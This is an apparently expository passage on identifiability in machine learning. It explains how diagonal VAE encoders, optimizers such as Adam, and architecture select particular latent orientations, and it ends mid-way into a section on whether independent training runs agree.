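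With ten latent variables, a diagonal covariance has 10 entries to learn, compared with 55 for a full one. Rolínek and colleagues assume that researchers originally chose the diagonal form for tractability and convenience, which is why their title includes "by accident". They credit *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* with the earlier suspicion that the diagonal form was responsible for disentanglement.

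### The noise budget

For a diagonal encoder and a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term for one image is

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

During training, the latent variables usually split into two groups, which Rolínek and colleagues call the polarized regime. Passive variables have means near 0 and standard deviations near 1. They match the prior, add almost nothing to the KL term, and have no effect on the decoder's output. Active variables have variances far below 1, so σⱼ² is negligible next to −log σⱼ² and can be dropped from the KL term. On five data sets, this simplified term came within 3 per cent of the exact one during the first tenth of training and stayed there until the end.

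If the KL term is fixed and only the rotation of the latent space and the noise can change, then the sum of the log σⱼ² over the active variables is also fixed, because rotations preserve the sum of the μⱼ². The product of these variables' standard deviations is therefore fixed too, so the encoder can make one variable more precise only by making another less precise.

Noise matters because it spoils the reconstruction. Let J be the Jacobian of the decoder at μ, the matrix whose j-th column cⱼ gives the change in the image per unit change in zⱼ. Small noise ε changes the image by about Jε. Since the noises are independent, the average squared error they cause is

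E‖Jε‖² = Σⱼ ‖cⱼ‖² σⱼ²

Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder with two latent variables x and y and three outputs, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Its columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths 50 and 3, so the noise costs 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ². Call the fixed product of the two standard deviations K. Since a² + b² is never less than 2ab,

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ² ≥ 2√(50 · 3) σₓσᵧ ≈ 24.5K

The minimum occurs when the two terms are equal, which gives y about four times as much noise as x. This makes sense because y affects the output much less.

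Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees changes the columns to (3, −4, 6)/√2 and (5, −2, 4)/√2. Their squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the minimum penalty rises to 2√(30.5 · 22.5)K, or 52.4K. Both latent variables now matter about equally, and neither can take much noise without adding substantially to the penalty.

To find the best orientation, note that the minimum cost is always 2‖c₁‖‖c₂‖K, and that the two columns span a parallelogram whose squared area is

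‖c₁‖²‖c₂‖² − (c₁ · c₂)²

For the original columns, this is 150 − 16 = 134. Rotating the latent space does not change the area, so the 45-degree version also gives 686.25 − 552.25 = 134. The product of the squared lengths is therefore 134 plus the square of the inner product c₁ · c₂. It is smallest when the columns are perpendicular and the inner product is zero, so the minimum cost over all orientations is 2√134 K, or 23.2K. The original decoder is only about 4.8 degrees of rotation from this minimum.

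| Orientation | Squared column lengths | Inner product | Minimum noise cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 50 and 3 | −4 | 24.5K |
| Rotated by 45° | 30.5 and 22.5 | 23.5 | 52.4K |
| Rotated by about 4.8° | 50.3 and 2.7 | 0 | 23.2K |

With more latent variables, the same argument uses Hadamard's inequality, which says that the product of the column lengths is at least the volume the columns span, with equality only if they are all perpendicular. The main theorem extends this to a nonlinear decoder, which has a different Jacobian Jᵢ at each image. It considers minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the reconstruction errors that the noise adds at each image, with the total KL term held fixed. Every local minimum is then a global one, and at every global minimum each Jᵢ has orthogonal columns. However, the theorem assumes that the orientation can be chosen separately at each image, while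 in a real network the same weights determine it at all images. The theorem therefore shows that the loss favors orthogonality, but does not guarantee that training achieves it everywhere.

The loss also does not determine an orientation for two perpendicular columns of equal length, because every rotation leaves them perpendicular and equally long. This happens with a linear decoder that produces only the left and right edges of the discs, because position and size vary equally and affect the edges equally strongly. In whole images, their effects differ. If the discs have slightly blurred outlines, enlarging one by a pixel causes twice the squared change of shifting it by a pixel, because enlarging moves the entire outline and shifting mainly moves its left and right sides. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) accordingly describes VAEs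 as separating factors by how much reconstruction variance each one causes.

### Linear VAEs and principal components

In the linear case one can write down all the solutions. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes data by perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance. These are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Its probabilistic version is a generative model with a linear decoder W and Gaussian noise of variance σ². Allen recalls that the likelihood is greatest at

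W = U(Λ − σ²I)^½ R

where U contains the leading eigenvectors, Λ the eigenvalues, and R is any rotation or reflection. The true posterior then has covariance σ²RᵀΛ⁻¹R. If the eigenvalues are all different, this matrix is diagonal only when R does no more than reorder the coordinates and flip their signs.

A diagonal encoder can thus match the true posterior at only a few of the infinitely many best decoders. At those decoders the ELBO reaches the maximum of the likelihood, and at every other R it is lower. The linear VAE therefore finds the principal components without any loss of fit. Allen credits this result to Lucas and colleagues (2019) and confirms it in a simulation. Encoders with diagonal and with full covariance both learned the optimal parameters, but only the diagonal ones aligned the latent axes with the principal components. The diagonal encoders also took noticeably longer to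 train, because only a few solutions were optimal for them, while infinitely many were optimal for the full-covariance encoders.

Linear ICA can recover the discs' position and size from their edges, but a linear VAE cannot because, like PCA, it uses only variances and covariances. The perpendicular solution can also differ from the process that made the data. If the true process were the decoder with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), the loss would be lowest at an orientation 4.8 degrees away from it.

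### Removing the diagonal restriction

If the restriction is the cause, removing it should reduce disentanglement. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes that vary in form, size, rotation and position. They compared a β-VAE (β = 4) with the same model using a full covariance matrix, an ordinary VAE, and a plain autoencoder, which has neither noise nor a prior. They scored disentanglement with a version of the MIG adapted to continuous factors. They also measured how far the columns of the decoder's Jacobian were from orthogonal, on a scale where 0 means orthogonal and a decoder with random weights scored 1.86.

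| Model | Disentanglement | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |
| VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 1.08 ± 0.15 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 1.73 ± 0.14 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.62 ± 0.03 |

The comparison between the two β-VAEs is the most informative because they differ only in the covariance. With a full covariance, the β-VAE loses most of its advantage over a plain autoencoder, and its decoder is almost as far from orthogonal as a random one. Among repeated runs of the diagonal β-VAE, those with more orthogonal decoders also scored higher. The best model scored only 0.33, with a wide spread between runs, so the loss does not come close to ensuring disentanglement on these images.

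Simon and colleagues used a similar test to challenge a common explanation of disentanglement, that it comes from the prior, which makes the latent variables independent. One part of the KL term, the total correlation, penalizes dependence between latent variables. Simon and colleagues point out that normalizing flows, which are invertible networks trained on the exact likelihood, are under the same pressure towards independence and do not normally disentangle. They then replaced a β-VAE's diagonal Gaussian encoder distribution with a more flexible one built from a flow. This should help the model match the prior, so if independence were the main cause, disentanglement should improve. Instead the MIG, averaged over ten seeds, fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes. Four other disentanglement scores also fell on both data sets.

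They also ran the reverse experiment, adding a penalty on non-orthogonal columns to normalizing flows. On synthetic data with orthogonal mixing, flows with and without the penalty fitted the data equally well, but only those with it came close to recovering the factors. Together, the two experiments make a good case that orthogonality explains much of why the factors are recovered. But neither shows that a VAE, which has both orthogonality and independence, could recover them without independence.

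Allen's experiments are consistent with this. On dSprites, both the MIG and the orthogonality of the decoder broadly increased with β for diagonal encoders but showed no clear trend for full ones. On photographs of faces, the two types of encoder gave reconstructions of similar quality. The latent variables divided fairly sharply into active and inactive ones with diagonal encoders, whereas their influence decreased smoothly with full encoders, as one would expect if the axes had no special status.

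### The ELBO as a penalized likelihood

Rolínek and colleagues analysed one part of the loss with the rest held fixed. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, state a theorem about the ELBO as a whole. Let f be the decoder's mean output, let 1/γ² be the variance of its noise, and choose the best encoder for each x. As γ grows, so that the decoder becomes nearly deterministic,

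ELBO(x) = log p(x) − c(x) + O(1/γ²)

c(x) = Σₖ log ‖∂f/∂zₖ‖ − log |det J|

with the derivatives taken at the latent vector that decodes to x. By Hadamard's inequality, the penalty c is never negative, and it is zero only if the columns of J are orthogonal. Gresele and colleagues had proposed the same quantity a year earlier as a penalty to add to the likelihood. According to the theorem, VAEs had been using it all along.

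The theorem makes the following assumptions.

- The prior makes the latent variables independent, with smooth densities that are positive everywhere and whose logarithms are concave. A Gaussian qualifies.
- The encoder's distribution is Gaussian with diagonal covariance, and the decoder's noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction.
- The encoder is flexible enough to reach the best mean and variance for every x.
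- The decoder's mean is an invertible function with as many outputs as inputs, and both it and its inverse have bounded first and second derivatives.

One might expect the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood to vanish along with the noise, and earlier work had assumed this. A short calculation shows why it does not. When the noise is small, the true posterior is approximately Gaussian, with inverse covariance γ²JᵀJ. The best diagonal Gaussian has variances 1/(γ²‖cₖ‖²), where cₖ is the k-th column of J. The KL divergence between the two is

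½ (Σₖ log ‖cₖ‖² − log det JᵀJ)

which is the penalty c. The factor γ² has cancelled. Both distributions shrink at the same rate, and the mismatch between a tilted ellipse and an upright one does not depend on their size.

The discs illustrate how this separates observationally equivalent models. Suppose the data are the two edge measurements, and models A and B both convert Gaussian latent variables to uniform ones before drawing. Their likelihoods are identical. In model A, position and size change the edges in perpendicular directions, so the penalty is zero. In model B, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the sine of the angle between the two directions. This is 0.12 nats at the 63-degree angle found earlier for one disc, and about 0.31 nats averaged over all discs. The discs' limited range violates the last assumption, so these figures are only an illustration. A VAE would therefore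 favour A. The tie described earlier for linear decoders does not apply, because converting to uniform variables makes both decoders nonlinear.

The theorem does not cover images, which have many more pixels than latent variables. To measure orthogonality for images, *From Core to Detail* (2026) replaces log |det J| with ½ log det JᵀJ. It also divides by the number of latent variables. Without that division, the three orientations in the table of noise costs have penalties of 0.06, 0.82 and 0 nats.

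Reizinger and colleagues checked the formula by fixing a decoder with non-orthogonal columns and training only the encoder, for values of γ² from 10 to 100,000. As γ² increased, the ELBO approached the penalized log-likelihood, not the plain one. They acknowledge that it is often unclear how large γ² must be in practice. This is a greater concern for the β-VAE, where the limit requires γ/√β to grow. Raising β moves the model away from that limit, yet people raise β because it improves disentanglement.

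Allen's explanation is that a larger β widens the encoder's distributions, so the pressure towards orthogonality covers more of the latent space. The distributions of neighbouring images also overlap and have to satisfy it together. This is plausible, but the theorem does not describe this regime.

### Later accounts and corrections

In *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?* (ICML 2024), Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla object that earlier explanations treat the decoder as linear near each image. They instead model it as a linear map M followed by a nonlinear function, and argue that minimizing the noise part of the reconstruction loss makes the columns of M orthogonal. They argue that this orthogonality allows a lower KL term, which brings similar images closer together in the latent space and so promotes disentanglement.

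Bhowal and colleagues' nonlinear model approximates trained decoders somewhat better than a linear one. For an ordinary VAE on dSprites, the error falls from 0.469 to 0.417. The improvement over Rolínek and colleagues' linearization of the noise cost is much smaller, from 0.668 to 0.664. Across three VAE variants and four data sets, models with higher mutual information gap (MIG) scores also had a more nearly orthogonal M. Bhowal and colleagues say the precise alignment of the latent space remains an open question.

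Allen criticizes the account because the division of a function into a linear and a nonlinear part is not well defined. One can multiply M by any invertible matrix and have the nonlinear part undo it. The decoder stays the same, but the columns of M can become orthogonal or stop being orthogonal. This is a serious objection, because we can then infer little about the decoder from the orthogonality of M unless something else fixes the division. The Jacobian of the whole decoder does not depend on how the decoder is divided.

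In an appendix to the 2026 revision of the same paper, Allen also reports errors in the proof of Reizinger and colleagues' theorem. One step requires that |‖a‖² − ‖b‖²| never exceed ‖a − b‖², which fails for a = 3 and b = 2, where the left side is 5 and the right side is 1. Another inequality omits a cross term, and a third step drops a term that depends on the decoder's second and higher derivatives. Allen concludes that the proof is invalid, but the theorem may still be true. The approximate calculation above and the experiment with a fixed decoder both led to the same formula, so until someone repairs the proof, the formula is a well-supported approximation.

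Allen's replacement starts from an exact identity. Among all Gaussian encoder distributions, the one that maximizes the ELBO has a covariance Σ satisfying

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) E_q[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

where d is the decoder, H contains its second derivatives and σ² is the variance of its noise. If the best Σ is diagonal, the expression on the right must be diagonal as well, which links the encoder's covariance to the decoder's derivatives without any linearization. An encoder restricted to diagonal covariances, though, need only satisfy the identity for the diagonal entries. The pressure on the others comes from the gap, which the model can narrow by changing the decoder until a diagonal covariance is the best one.

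The identity also concerns an average over the encoder's distribution, and the off-diagonal entries of the two terms inside the average could cancel each other. Allen suggests that such qualifications may explain why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently in practice.

Allen defines disentanglement more strictly than most, as a factorization of the density of the decoder's outputs into independent one-dimensional parts. This requires the columns to be orthogonal and the length of each column to depend only on its own latent variable. Whole images of the discs fail the second condition. A larger disc has a longer outline, so shifting it changes more pixels, which makes the column for position longer. Position and size would not count as disentangled under this definition, although most people would want a network to find them.

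### A property of the loss

These accounts differ in details, but all of them attribute the selection to the loss function. Every rotation gives the same likelihood, but the ELBO of a diagonal encoder varies with rotation. In the linear case with distinct eigenvalues, any optimizer that reaches the ELBO's maximum returns the principal components, regardless of its starting point and path. If the same optimizer maximized the exact likelihood instead, its starting point and path would determine which of the equally good rotations it returned.

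The penalty is the kind of inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues called for, although it comes from an approximation that people had regarded as a flaw they had to accept. A better approximation can therefore give a worse representation. Simon and colleagues used a flow-based encoder that could match the true posterior more closely than a diagonal one, and disentanglement scores fell.

The encoder's restriction to one variance per latent variable was visible in the code, but Rolínek and colleagues explained its effect on orientation about five years after VAEs were introduced in 2013. Their explanation covers only cases in which the loss differs between orientations. When the loss is the same, as with columns of equal length in a linear decoder, the architecture, the optimizer or the seed determines the orientation.

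## What architecture and optimization can select

Under simple conditions, plain gradient descent is equally likely to find any rotation of a latent space when all rotations give the same loss. But most networks in use have some component that treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, so training can favour particular orientations.

### Why gradient descent leaves the orientation to chance

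Take an autoencoder for the discs that learns only to reconstruct images, with no noise and no prior. Its encoder ends with a linear layer that outputs two latent variables, and its decoder begins with a linear layer that reads them. Multiplying the encoder's last weights by a rotation matrix Q, and the decoder's first weights by Qᵀ, rotates the latent space and leaves every reconstruction as it was. (With the diagonal encoder of a VAE, the loss would change.)

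Let θ be the vector of all the network's weights, and let R be the matrix that makes this change to θ. R is orthogonal, because it only rotates groups of weights. The loss L stays the same:

L(Rθ) = L(θ)

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives Rᵀ∇L(Rθ) = ∇L(θ). Since RRᵀ is the identity matrix,

∇L(Rθ) = R∇L(θ)

A step of gradient descent with step size η, taken from the rotated starting point, is therefore

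Rθ − η∇L(Rθ) = R(θ − η∇L(θ))

This is the rotated version of the step from the original starting point. The same holds for every later step, so the two runs remain rotated copies of each other throughout training.

If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, rotating them doesn't change their distribution. θ and Rθ are then equally likely starting points, and so are the solutions they lead to. This holds for every rotation R, so the final orientation is uniformly random across seeds. Even if training recovered position and size perfectly except for a rotation, the latent axes would come within 5 degrees of the true ones, up to order and sign, in only about 11 per cent of runs.

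The argument also covers stochastic gradient descent, because the loss on each batch of images has the same symmetry. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) uses a version of the argument for rotations of the input data, and lists momentum and a penalty on the sum of squared weights among the additions that preserve the symmetry. The Gaussian distribution of the initial weights matters, as *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) also notes. A uniform distribution would change under rotation.

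Only the orientation has to be random. Gradient descent may still strongly favour solutions with certain properties that rotation does not change, such as which images the autoencoder reconstructs well.

### What breaks the symmetry

Most activation functions act on each coordinate separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero. It leaves the vector (1, 0) unchanged but turns (−1, 0), the same vector rotated by 180 degrees, into (0, 0). If such a function acts directly on the latent variables, the next layer can no longer undo every rotation, so the loss depends on their orientation.

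Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether the directions along which an activation function is applied affect where activations end up. He trained small autoencoders on images of digits and objects, using gradient descent with momentum and Gaussian initial weights so that little else would favour particular axes. He applied the tanh function along directions he chose rather than along the usual coordinates, which correspond to individual neurons. After training, the activations clustered around some of the chosen directions and did not tend to align with the usual coordinates. No activation function came immediately before the layer he measured, so the clustering was not simply the function's direct output. Activations therefore favour the coordinates of individual neurons only if the architecture makes them do so.

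Sparsity penalties also break the symmetry. Like the sum of absolute weights, the sum of the latent variables' absolute values depends on the rotation, and penalizing it favours representations in which few latent variables are active at once. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) adds normalizers and initializers to the things that can single out directions.

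An optimizer can select among equivalent solutions even when the loss and the initialization are perfectly symmetric. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. As a result, weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large gradients. On the first step, each weight changes in proportion to g/(|g| + ε), where g is its gradient and ε is a tiny constant, so the change depends almost entirely on the sign of g.

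Suppose that the direction of steepest descent is (2, 1). Gradient descent moves along (2, 1), while Adam moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the direction of steepest descent becomes (0.71, 2.12). Adam again moves along (1, 1), which is the direction (1, 0) in the original coordinates. Gradient descent still moves along (2, 1) in the original coordinates.

*Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that Adam's update commutes with a rotation or reflection for all gradients only if the transformation does no more than reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. Suppose only one weight has a nonzero gradient, of size t. A rotation spreads this gradient over several coordinates as tu₁, tu₂ and so on. Adam then takes steps of tuᵢ/(t|uᵢ| + ε), whereas rotating its original step would give tuᵢ/(t + ε). The two agree only if every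 uᵢ is 0, 1 or −1.

Linear ICA leaves the same two things undetermined, order and sign, but this doesn't mean that Adam recovers the factors. Breaking the symmetry removes the reason to expect a uniformly random orientation. Training may still return different orientations on different runs, and even if it always returns the same one, that orientation may not be the true one.

### Outliers in the residual stream

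The best-studied example comes from transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer reads and adds to these vectors, which together are called the residual stream. Layers read and write through matrices that can absorb a rotation of the stream, so its individual coordinates should have no special role. But machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other.

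Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. They also measured the kurtosis across each vector's coordinates, using the convention in which a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Features that point in random directions should give a value close to 3. The real activations had a far higher kurtosis, and randomly rotating them reduced it to almost exactly 3.

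They then tested possible causes one at a time. Layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer, usually has a separate adjustable scale for each coordinate. Replacing it with a single-scale version did not remove the outliers. Limited numerical precision could also favour the coordinate axes, but rotating all the matrices of a trained model hardly changed its loss.

In a further experiment, they trained transformers with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the layers used to compute. Another model used a different rotation each time a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream, and only small traces of outliers remained. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one. Good performance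 therefore does not require the outliers, which seem to arise only when many layers share the same coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues tentatively blamed Adam, the strongest remaining operation that depends on the coordinates, but did not train a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus later trained a 12-million-parameter model both with and without Adam in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. The model's kurtosis, this time with 3 subtracted, rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, although SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

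Kaul, Ma and colleagues (*From Attention to Activation*, 2025) made a similar comparison with models of about 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The table shows kurtosis, without subtracting 3, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
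|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp, which also scales each weight's step separately | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times as long | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times as long | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |

The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam is the most informative because the two differ only in the coordinates in which the optimizer works. Both reach about the same perplexity, but the outliers disappear with OrthoAdam.

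Besides Adam, the choice of normalization and attention function also affects the outliers. All the models in the table had a single normalization scale and a modified attention function that lets a token attend to nothing. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but went back to a separate scale for each coordinate, kurtosis rose to 381. When they kept the single scale but restored the usual attention function, it rose to 323. Elhage and colleagues were right that normalization alone doesn't explain the outliers, but it can produce them without Adam.

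An outlier coordinate may not correspond to anything a person would recognize. Kaul and colleagues suggest that the outliers are artefacts of the optimizer and carry no meaningful feature, because they appear in the same coordinates whatever the input. In this case, training has selected a basis that does not separate factors of variation.

### When the optimizer changes the function

Optimizers can also select between different functions that fit equally well. The classic case is a linear classifier, which labels a point x by the sign of w · x. If one line separates the two classes, many others do too. With the usual logistic loss, the weights keep growing during training and only their direction settles. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) summarizes what earlier work proved about this direction. SGD converges to the separating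 line that maximizes the distance to the nearest data point, which is |w · x| for that point divided by the length of w. Adam, with a suitable learning rate, instead maximizes |w · x| for the nearest point divided by the largest absolute weight.

An example with two points shows the difference. The positive example is at (2, 1), the negative one is at (−2, −1), and the weights start at zero. Every gradient is parallel to (2, 1), so gradient descent ends with w in that direction. Adam removes the difference in scale between the coordinates and ends with w along (1, 1), if we ignore ε. Both classifiers are correct on the training data, but the one trained with gradient descent labels a new point at (2, −3) positive, and the one trained with Adam labels it negative.

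Rotating the data only rotates the solution that gradient descent finds, but it can change the shape of Adam's. DePavia and colleagues studied a small ReLU network with two clusters of positive examples, one above the other, and a cluster of negative examples to their left. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent learns a straight boundary here, while a simplified Adam that uses only the signs of the gradients learns a bent one. DePavia and colleagues proved that for any nontrivial rotation, however small, there are data of this type that, once rotated, lead the simplified Adam to learn a straight boundary. In their experiments, a rotation of less than 6 degrees also led ordinary Adam to learn a straight boundary, which was worse than the one gradient descent learned.

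These theorems prove that optimizers select among equivalent solutions, but they establish little about representations because a linear classifier has no latent variables. If we split it into two linear layers, w is their product, and rotating the hidden layer leaves w unchanged. Even if gradient descent always found the same w, the symmetry argument implies that the hidden axes would point in random directions.

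Singh (2026) examined this kind of hidden rotation directly in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. He tested nine optimizers on recovering a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3, meaning that all its rows are combinations of three patterns. There were too few measurements to determine the matrix without knowing its rank. The model represented the matrix as a product UVᵀ, which doesn't change if the same rotation multiplies both factors. Four of the optimizers preserve this symmetry during training, including gradient descent and scalar-Adam, a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights. The other five, including Adam and RMSProp, do not.

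All nine fitted the measurements almost perfectly. Each of the first four recovered the matrix with a relative error below 0.3 at its best learning rate, while none of the other five did at any rate tested. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates. When Singh changed Adam step by step into scalar-Adam, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.20, which is good evidence that scaling each coordinate separately caused the higher error.

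Symmetry doesn't fully explain how well an optimizer recovers the matrix. Even an optimizer that used only the signs of averaged gradients recovered it almost perfectly when the learning rate decreased slowly enough, while one of Singh's designs had the symmetry and still did worse than Adam. Singh proves that an optimizer without memory respects the symmetry if and only if its update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where G is the gradient and H can be any matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. The choice of H affects, among other things, how fast the optimizer strengthens weak patterns relative to strong ones.

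Singh found the same effect in transformers. An attention head uses one matrix to compute queries and another to compute keys, and only a product of the two affects the model's output. He trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside each head. Under gradient descent or scalar-Adam, they remained equivalent apart from rounding errors. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products differed by 56 per cent. The choice between equivalent parameters can therefore have practical consequences later, even though it doesn't change the model's predictions at the time.

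*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat the optimizer as an inductive bias and design it to produce the solutions they want. In one example, small networks learned three versions of a digit-recognition task in sequence. From the same starting weights, the optimizer Shampoo produced representations that occupied fewer dimensions than SGD's or those of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Shampoo is one of the four optimizers that respect the symmetry in Singh's experiment, so an optimizer can influence how many dimensions a representation occupies without favouring any particular axes within them.

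### Behaviour on prompts that never occur

Language models show a similar non-identifiability in their behaviour. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, trained a small transformer on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. These strings follow two rules: they contain equally many a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data, and the likelihood is the same however the model completes it. The model could still follow the first rule by adding "bb", which would give three of each letter.

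After ordinary training, the model kept the counts equal on an average of 43.7 per cent of such prompts across 20 seeds. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two other versions with an extra loss on prompts of this kind. The adversarial version learned from completions with unequal counts, and the oracle version from completions with equal counts.

| Training | Validation loss | Prompts with equal counts | Range across runs |
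|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34–63% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The validation losses are nearly the same, so ordinary test data would hardly distinguish the three models. The result for ordinary training is evidence of selection, because the likelihood did not favour keeping the counts equal on these prompts. Reizinger and colleagues took chance to be zero, the rate for an untrained network. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, calculated a stricter baseline of 15 per cent, for a model that chooses every token at random. All 20 runs were well above 15 per cent.

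But the preference is incomplete, since the average model broke the rule more often than it kept it. It was also easy to override, as the additional loss moved the rate to 0 or 83 per cent with little effect on performance on ordinary strings. Reizinger and colleagues don't report how heavily they weighted this loss, so it is unclear how small a weight would have been enough. Further training on inputs that the original data left out may therefore undo what training selects by default.

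The experiment also doesn't show whether the preference came from the transformer, the ReLU activations or AdamW, because it used all three together. Mészáros and colleagues compared architectures on the same task. Transformers kept the counts equal on 66 per cent of prompts, an older recurrent network called the LSTM on 38 per cent, and Mamba, a newer recurrent design, on 30 per cent, all with similar test losses. These figures are the best values reached during training, so they are not directly comparable with the 43.7 per cent. The order reversed for strings of b's followed by an even number of a's. The LSTM kept the number of a's even on all prompts that broke the other rule, while the transformer did so on only 7 per cent. Architecture therefore matters, but no architecture favours the intended rule in every language.

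Mészáros and colleagues suggest that simplicity explains part of this. On the original task, the transformer first learned to put a's before b's, which they consider the simpler rule, and later to produce equal numbers of each.

### Nearly equal models without in-context learning

Prompts with a probability of exactly zero are a special case, since real text contains many oddities. Reizinger and colleagues therefore also considered prompts that are very rare. They studied in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American" and a new name, the model continues with a nationality.

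The construction starts from a distribution p over documents for which an earlier theorem guarantees in-context learning if the prompt contains enough examples. A second distribution, q, is identical to p except after prompts with exactly n examples. There, q moves the probabilities of p's two most likely answers close to their average and makes the second answer slightly more likely than the first. The most likely answer under q is then wrong, so in-context learning fails on those prompts.

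Averaging the two probabilities at most roughly halves the larger one, so the KL divergence from p to q is at most about 0.69 nats (ln 2) times the probability that a document consists of n examples in the required format. This probability falls exponentially as n grows. If each additional example halves it, the divergence is below a millionth of a nat with 20 examples. A model can therefore come arbitrarily close to p in KL divergence and still lack in-context learning on such prompts.

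The result is weaker than it may sound because the construction uses a different q for each prompt length. A q that fails on prompts with n examples can still learn from prompts with more or fewer. Like Theorem 1, the result shows only that a bad model exists, not that training would find it. A network would have to acquire both a general ability to learn in context and an exception for one prompt length, which seems unlikely unless the training data reward the exception. The proposition does establish that low loss alone cannot explain why language models learn in context.

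### Identifiability with training included

Reizinger and colleagues suggest treating inductive biases as something like a prior over models, because training reaches some equivalent models more often than others. A property that the likelihood does not determine might then be identifiable among the solutions that the optimizer can reach.

Existing theory is far from explaining which solutions architecture and optimization select. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position: An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, point out that identifiability results usually assume infinite data and training that reaches the global optimum, so they don't cover initialization or networks whose loss stops improving before the optimum. The paper calls for a broader theory covering training dynamics, finite data, architecture and optimizers,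 and sets out research questions for developing it.

Singh's classification of optimizers is a step toward predicting which solution training selects, since it gives an exact condition under which hidden rotations cannot affect the learned function. But it covers only what makes no difference to an optimizer. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing which solutions the optimizer tends to produce, and Caples and Neuhaus list as an open question exactly how Adam aligns features with the coordinate axes.

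## Whether independent training runs agree

Researchers can check whether training selects the same solution each time without knowing how it selects. They train a network twice on the same data, changing only the seed, and compare the two representations. The result depends on what counts as agreement. If one representation has a disc's position followed by its size, and the other has size followed by position, most people would say the runs agree, but comparing them coordinate by coordinate would show no match.

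### Fourteen thousand autoencoders

The largest early experiment suggested that runs often disagree. Locatello and colleagues published their impossibility theorem with a study of more than 12,000 models, which they later extended to over 14,000. They trained six variants of the VAE, each of which adds a different penalty to the loss, at six penalty strengths on eight data sets, with 50 seeds for each combination. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and optimizer and ten latent variables, so only the seed differed within each group of 50.

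Locatello and colleagues compared six methods for learning disentangled representations and found that the seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more for disentanglement than the choice of method. They also could not tell good runs from bad ones without labels for the true factors. In Rolínek and colleagues' experiments, the β-VAE's scores also varied widely between runs.

Disentanglement scores compare a run with the true factors, not with another run. But some scores, such as the mutual information gap, don't depend on the order or sign of the latent variables, so two runs that differ on such a score must differ by more than order and sign. Equal scores would not show that two runs agree, since the runs could mix the factors in different ways.

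These results are compatible with the earlier finding that a VAE's loss is lower for some orientations than for others, because a run may stop before it reaches the lowest loss. Several orientations may also share the lowest loss, as they do for a linear decoder when two factors affect the image equally.

Most of the penalties push the latent variables towards independence, and vectors sampled from the encoder's distribution did become less correlated. But people normally use the encoder's mean as the representation, and a stronger penalty made the means more correlated for the β-VAE and for β-TCVAE, a variant that directly penalizes dependence between latent variables.

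### Consistency and correctness

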